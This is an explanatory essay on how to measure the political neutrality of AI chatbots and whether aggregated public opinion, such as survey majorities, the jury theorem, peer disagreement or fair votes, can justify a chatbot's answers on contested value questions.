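The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. For Grok, the centre-right Moderates were almost as close. But none of the differences between parties was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that any model favours a party. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

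The measure makes "closest" hard to interpret. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal. Its distance from a party would be 1 wherever the party mildly agreed or disagreed, and 2 wherever the party completely agreed or disagreed. The closest party would therefore be the one with the mildest answers, whether it was on the left or the right.

The supposedly neutral prompts may also have encouraged agreement. In the researchers' example, the neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mainly against any proposal under neutral prompts. The five models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender (an average of +0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading agreement with a proposal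 as a political position, and they had not yet finished checking the ratings against human judgments.

On 77 of the 107 proposals, most of the texts OpenAI's model wrote were balanced, far more than for any other model. In the Washington Post's test, however, OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers. The two tests used different versions of the model and differed in language, country and task. Either result alone would be a poor guide to how the company's chatbots treat politics in general.

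### What "neutral" could mean

A chatbot's answers also depend on what counts as neutral. If it followed expert opinion, it would say that a carbon tax is cheaper than fuel-economy standards. If it followed the majority in Sapienza and Zingales's survey, it would not. A midpoint between the two main US parties wouldn't have helped, because neither had embraced the tax at the time.

The Swedish proposal for a third legal gender shows how a midpoint can change which model looks biased. Three parties fully supported it (+2), four fully opposed it (−2) and one was mildly opposed (−1), so the average party position was

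(3 × 2 − 4 × 2 − 1) / 8 = −0.375

Grok scored −0.46, very close to this average, while the other models averaged +0.83. Grok is the outlier among the models, but on this proposal it is the closest to the middle of the parties. Weighting each party by its number of voters would give another midpoint.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no position is free of politics, including a moderate one, and that saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Presenting every side can mislead users when the evidence for one side is much weaker. The researchers conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality, and that different situations call for different approximations, such as refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views or labelling an answer as biased.

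Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a testable definition of political neutrality. They ask supporters and opponents of a policy how much they approve of each answer, then discard an answer if another gets higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

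The study covered 20 divisive US issues and had 7,434 participants. Approval was scored from 0 to 1. Each balanced answer had one short paragraph per side and ended with an acknowledgment that people reasonably disagree.

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
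| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

On average, both sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers, so a small gap in approval isn't enough. The balanced answer was the most neutral one on 60% of the issues, and people approved of it only slightly less than of an answer that argued their own side. Abortion was an exception, with conservatives' approval dropping by 26%.

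The definition also doesn't require every issue to divide the left from the right. Participants' views on the death penalty were almost unrelated to whether they were liberal or conservative on other issues. An answer opposing the death penalty may therefore be one-sided without being especially "left-leaning," the label that the Washington Post's categories would suggest.

Equal approval has limits as a guide for an adviser. It gives both sides the same influence even if one is much larger, though Stray and colleagues say it could be adapted to reflect their sizes. They tested it only on value-driven policy questions. On a factual question, an answer could win equal approval by being vague about something one side gets wrong.

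A model can also follow one group's values even if nobody chose that group as a reference point. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked language models to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. The eight most consistent models chose the same five as a sample of 140 AI practitioners: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. A representative US sample had put performance in its top five instead of fairness. The study used older models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, and their answers didn't always match the priorities they applied when ranking software requirements.

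These differences matter for regulation. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* points out that the administration's effort doesn't yet include guidance on defining or measuring ideological bias. A contractor could meet the requirement by one measure and fail it by another, so until the government specifies a measure, companies can choose the one that suits them.

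## Can combined opinion justify a position?

Approval scores and party positions can show whether a chatbot's answer favours one side, but not whether that side is right. If a chatbot says the law should require the energy-saving mode because most people think so, its developer needs a reason to treat the majority's view as support for that answer. Philosophers have offered three reasons: opinions are evidence of the truth, people should move their views towards those of equally able judges who disagree with them, and a fair count deserves respect even when its result is wrong.

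Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains why it is hard to tell which of these reasons fits a moral question. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their beliefs are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski on a joint holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, and they need a fair compromise. Emma and Fred disagree about whether they have a duty to give their holiday money to charity. One of them may be mistaken, as in the cinema case, but they may not agree on what would count as evidence. Robinson assumes that moral facts exist, and notes that if they don't, compromise may be the only sensible approach.

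### Opinion as evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument that majorities find the truth. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, and that knowing whether one voter is right says nothing about the others. For an odd number of voters *n*,

probability that the majority is right = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

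where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With 101 voters, the sum covers every case in which at least 51 are right.

| Chance that one voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 16% | 0.1% |

Larger groups do better if *p* is above one half, with the probability approaching 100%, and worse if *p* is below one half.

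Voters' mistakes are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never speak to one another can still make the same error, because they rely on the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking. Suppose the news coverage of the energy-saving mode has a 75% chance of being sound and is otherwise misleading. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 if it is sound and 0.4 if it is misleading. A voter's overall chance of being right is still 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. But a majority of 101 voters is now right only 74% of the time, compared with 84% if their mistakes were independent. Adding voters cannot raise this above 75%, because a very large group is right only when the coverage is sound.

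A popular chatbot could become such a shared source of error. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced users' judgments. If a developer surveyed people who had already asked its chatbot about an issue and used the results as a reference point, some of the apparent agreement would come from the chatbot's own earlier answers.

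The theorem also gives no general reason to prefer the public to experts, because experts can vote too (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*). If eleven experts are each right with probability 0.7, their majority is right 92% of the time. It would take about 200 laypeople, each right with probability 0.55, to match them.

It is unclear what it means to be "right" with probability 0.55 on a value question. According to the encyclopedia, the theorem requires only a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote, and this standard needn't rest on moral facts that hold independently of what anyone thinks. Suppose a society has accepted the principle that the law may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. A vote on the energy-saving mode could then be right or wrong by that principle, and competence would mean skill at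 applying it. This lets the theorem apply for people who accept the principle, but many policy disputes are about which principle to accept.

If moral facts hold independently of what people think, competence means a tendency to recognise them, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Robinson warns that finding the correct moral theory may be like finding the correct theory in physics, where a popular vote would produce an inaccurate "folk physics". *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes a similar worry about AI advisers, raised by the philosophers Klincewicz and Frank. If nobody has a reliable way of knowing objective moral facts, a system that its designers treat as a "moral microscope" for them may mistake bias for fact.

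Steingrüber and Baum also find a tension in the argument. People often propose a vote because they are unsure whether the question has a correct answer, but the jury theorem assumes that it does. Voters may also be answering different questions. A car owner who opposes the rule because it would make her late may be reporting what is best for her rather than misjudging the public good. Adding her vote to those of people who were judging the public good makes the total hard to interpret as evidence of anything.

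### Moving towards people who disagree

Suppose two engineers study the same test data. They have been right equally often in the past, so philosophers would call them epistemic peers. One is 90% confident that the mode saves at least 10% of a car's energy, and the other is 30% confident. Under the equal weight view, a conciliatory position, both should move to 60%.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view by arguing that denying it has an absurd consequence. If the first engineer sticks to her opinion whenever the two disagree, after a hundred disagreements she will have counted about a hundred mistakes by her colleague. She could conclude that she is the better engineer without checking a single answer. Elga extends the view to unequal advisers, giving more than equal weight to those better placed than oneself and less to those worse placed.

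The opposing, steadfast view holds that someone who has assessed the evidence correctly may keep her conclusion, because another person's error doesn't change what the evidence supports. Philip Pettit, who proposed combining opinions on the premises, takes a similar position on issues such as abortion. He thinks changing one's mind merely because people one respects disagree would be an abdication of responsibility.

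Each position has a drawback. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* uses the example of two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, their disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his own, and he loses a way of catching his mistakes. The equal weight view, on the other hand, undermines itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not all philosophers accept it, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it. Its supporters could exempt the view from its own rule, but they would have to explain why other disputed philosophical claims don't deserve the same exemption.

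Both positions also depend on knowing who one's peers are. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which discusses the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's work, contrasts everyday disagreements with idealised cases in which two peers have shared all their evidence. Everyday disagreements involve many people over long periods, and nobody can easily tell who is better placed to judge.

Moral disagreements make this harder still, because two people who disagree about abortion have no record of past results to compare, as the engineers do. Each could check how often the other has been right about related questions, such as when killing is justified, but they probably disagree about those too. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this as a feature of "radical moral disagreements", in which the two sides differ about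 values and about what counts as evidence, expertise and trustworthy knowledge, and the dispute persists even when conditions for discussion are good.

If someone counts as peers only people who share her other moral views, nearly all her peers will be on her side, and their disagreement will seldom give her reason to doubt her position. If she requires only intelligence, good information and careful thought, she will find peers on both sides. The second test seems fairer because it doesn't assume that she is right about everything else, but it still doesn't support adopting the majority's conclusion. If all 1,000 people in the invented survey were peers and each was certain, averaging their views would give 60% confidence that the law should require the mode. With that average, a chatbot has reason to express doubt rather than side with the 600.

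### Respect for a fair count

The loser of an election can think the winner's policies are wrong and still have a reason to accept the result, because everyone had an equal say and the country needed a single decision. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, contrasts this purely procedural view of democracy with one that judges decisions by whether they are correct.

Steingrüber and Baum examine the procedural argument as it applies to AI. Reasonable disagreement about values leaves a "justificatory gap". A decision by the people affected might fill it, with a political justification instead of a theoretical one. The political philosopher David Estlund adds a reason not to leave the decision to experts. He grants that some people may have better political judgment than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could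 rightly object to being ruled by them.

But a vote specifically justifies making people comply with a decision they oppose. Steingrüber and Baum therefore ask whether an AI system's values coerce anyone. Their example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, nobody has coerced her. But if that assistant has become the only practical way to shop, the people who chose its values have restricted her freedom and must justify doing so.

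A chatbot that only gives advice rarely coerces people in this way. It gives answers for the user to believe, or at least take seriously, and a fair count isn't a reason for belief. A driver should probably obey a speed limit that a legitimate parliament has passed, but she doesn't have to think the limit is sensible. Similarly, a fair vote for the energy-saving rule would give her a reason to follow it once it became law, but not a reason to believe the 600 were right. The procedural argument is therefore weakest for advice, where the evidence argument would be most useful.

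An election also has features that a survey lacks, such as a legal definition of who may vote and the chance to reverse the result later. Companies that run consultations have so far kept the final decision.

The argument applies better to decisions about what a chatbot will refuse to do, especially if people have few alternatives. If a government required everyone to apply for benefits through one chatbot, people could not avoid its rules and would have a strong claim to a say in them. Steingrüber and Baum note that policymakers could also reduce coercion by ensuring that several systems with different values are available. If the systems really did differ, this would help users no matter who wrote the rules, so it weakens the case for preferring a public vote to a panel of experts.

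### Wrong majorities and borrowed beliefs

Majorities have endorsed slavery and other grave wrongs. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that the popularity of a discriminatory policy would not show that it was just. A model that resisted a common prejudice might even be criticized for failing to represent human values.

Defenders of combined opinion can reply that experts and rulers have endorsed the same wrongs, so the alternatives are no safer. The comparison is fair, and realistic forms of the jury theorem allow for large groups that share an error. But the comparison doesn't help a developer recognise which of today's majorities are wrong.

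Another reply is to set limits that opinion can't override. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train AI systems to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let them adapt to people's differing values only where those limits allow it. They add that negotiation among people whose values violate the limits could end up endorsing those values. Their proposal would stop a chatbot from repeating a popular falsehood about a minority. It might not have stopped one from defending slavery, which was legal in many places that practised it. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. A developer could add basic rights to the limits, but would have to justify them by moral argument rather than by opinion, which the limits are meant to overrule.

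A more general objection is that what people believe doesn't by itself show what is right. This is true of slavery, but on some questions opinion is part of what makes an answer correct. Steingrüber and Baum mention talking too loudly in public and blocking other people on an escalator. Whether it is rude to stand on the left of an escalator depends on what people in that city expect, so a survey of them is close to the best possible evidence. The objection matters much less for advice on etiquette than for advice on punishment or abortion. Many questions fall in between, such as whether someone should tell a joke at work. Her colleagues' opinions determine whether the joke will offend them, but don't by themselves determine whether she should tell it.

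Philosophers call adopting a moral view on trust "moral deference". Even if a group's view is correct, a person who defers to it may not understand it. Someone who believes eating meat is wrong only because a chatbot said so may not be able to explain why, apply the view to a new case or tell when an exception makes sense. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues draw on John Stuart Mill, who warned that beliefs people never have to defend become "dead dogma". *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that people who let AI make moral decisions for them risk losing the ability to make their own.

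Still, deference is sometimes reasonable. A father whose son has hit a neighbour's child may know that he can't judge the matter fairly, and do better to trust a friend's judgment. It would be odd for him to act on his own biased judgment because he understands it better. But unlike a majority in a survey, the friend knows both families and can explain her reasoning.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes rules for when people should defer to AI systems that outperform human experts. He argues that a system's output should be one reason among others and should not replace the user's own reasons. Users should withhold or reconsider deference if

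- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making mistakes
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider.

A contested value question meets the first condition almost automatically, because nobody can validate a system's answers to it. It arguably meets the third as well if groups with an equal claim to competence disagree. By Lange's standards, a user should hardly ever simply defer to a chatbot on such a question.

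Chatbots could try to reduce deference by giving reasons as well as conclusions, but this may have little effect. In the ChatGPT study, the advice influenced users whether or not it came with a justification, which suggests that many people facing a dilemma want any answer that settles it. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* recommends exposing users to sound and convincing moral reasoning, but warns that an assistant that reasons only from a user's own principles can become an echo chamber.

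### Who chooses the rule

Every method of combining opinions needs a rule for weighting them, and people disagree about the rule too. Suppose the 400 car owners in the survey want to weight views by stake in the outcome, which would give them 70% of the weight, while the other 600 respondents want to count everyone equally. If the organisers put the rule to a vote, equal weighting wins by 60% to 40% when everyone counts equally, but stake weighting wins by 70% to 30% when votes are weighted by stake. The organisers therefore have to choose a rule before the vote can settle anything.

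Robinson illustrates the same problem with a seat belt law. People who disagree about the law may also disagree about whether to settle the matter by compromise or by treating opinions as evidence, and then about how to settle that disagreement. However many levels there are, a designer has to choose a starting point. Steingrüber and Baum call the democratic version the "bootstrapping problem", because a vote can't justify its own rules.

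The choice of rule matters in practice even when people largely agree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts for which three people had judged several AI responses. On 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three people found more than one response acceptable. Using the same judgments, the researchers ranked response A above B when they counted only the single winner for each prompt, but B above A when they counted every response with majority support.

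Robinson suggests that designers should minimise moral risk, which depends on how likely a moral mistake is and how bad it would be. One such rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. Suppose Emma and Fred would lose 10 points by keeping their holiday money if they have a duty to give it away, and 1 point by giving it away if they don't. If the probability of the duty is 10%, keeping the money has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and giving it away has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so under this rule they should give it away.

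This is a sensible way to account for serious warnings, but it lets an unlikely view decide the matter if the stakes are high enough under that view. The designer has to make further contested value judgments about how to compare one theory's points with another's, and whether to treat the number of people who hold a view as its probability of being true.

A designer who follows her own moral theory also has to start from some assumption, so the regress isn't a special reason to reject combined opinion. The regress also matters less when many ways of weighting the groups lead to the same result. In the survey, the energy-saving rule keeps its majority as long as car owners have less than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the weight. Someone who would give them 40% and someone who would give them 50% can both accept that a majority supports the rule, without settling their disagreement. A developer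 could report that range instead of defending a single weight.

### What each kind of answer requires

The arguments above set different demands for different answers. For the energy-saving rule, a chatbot could reply in three ways.

| Kind of answer | Example | What the developer has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The law should require the mode." | That the position is right, or probably right |
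| Recommendation under a stated rule | "If everyone's view counts equally, the law should require the mode." | That the data are sound and the rule is a reasonable one to use |
| Distributional answer | "Of 1,000 people surveyed, 60% support the rule. Most car owners oppose it." | That the data are sound and the chosen groups don't mislead |

Recorded opinion alone can seldom justify a verdict on a contested value question. The argument that opinion is evidence depends on people's competence to judge the question, which nobody can measure. Moving towards the views of one's peers leads to doubt. A fair count of opinions gives people a reason to comply with the result, but not to believe it is right. A verdict can still rest on moral argument. If a user asks whether slavery was wrong, a chatbot should say yes, and its answer shouldn't depend on a poll.

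A recommendation under a stated rule needs less justification, because a user who rejects the rule can set the recommendation aside. The chatbot has to state the rule in the answer itself, as the problems with Delphi's unlabelled verdicts showed. The developer also needs a reason for choosing that rule, since users may treat whichever rule the chatbot mentions as the default.

A distributional answer requires the least justification, but it still depends on earlier choices about the data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes how researchers can obtain high agreement scores by removing the raters or labels that differ from the rest. A chatbot that relied on such data would report a consensus that the researchers had partly created. The answer also has to show opposed groups where they exist. Neuman warns that a single moderate answer can hide several clusters of judgments based on incompatible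 values.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think radical moral disagreements typically have no principled middle ground, because several coherent moral frameworks support opposite conclusions. A middle position on such an issue may also have few supporters. The researchers also criticise chatbot experiments that count a move towards the midpoint as success. A person whose answer about immigration moves from 7 to 4 on a rating scale may have reconsidered, but may instead have grown tired or deferred to the chatbot.

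Kazeev and Phan explain that a model has distributional pluralism when its answers vary in the same proportions as people's preferences. If such a model told 60% of its users that the law should require the mode and the other 40% that it should not, its answers would match the survey perfectly. But each user would hear only a verdict, whereas a distributional answer would tell them that people disagreed.

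Reports of opinion can influence people too. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) used personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum to test how people respond to a group's verdicts, and found that both the group's division and which side seemed more certain affected participants' responses. The study suggests that AI systems could report both without treating popularity or certainty as a sign of being right. For the energy-saving rule, a chatbot could say that 60% of those surveyed support it and that its opponents seem more certain. Some users would probably move towards the opponents just because they seem more certain, so the chatbot should also explain why each side holds its view.
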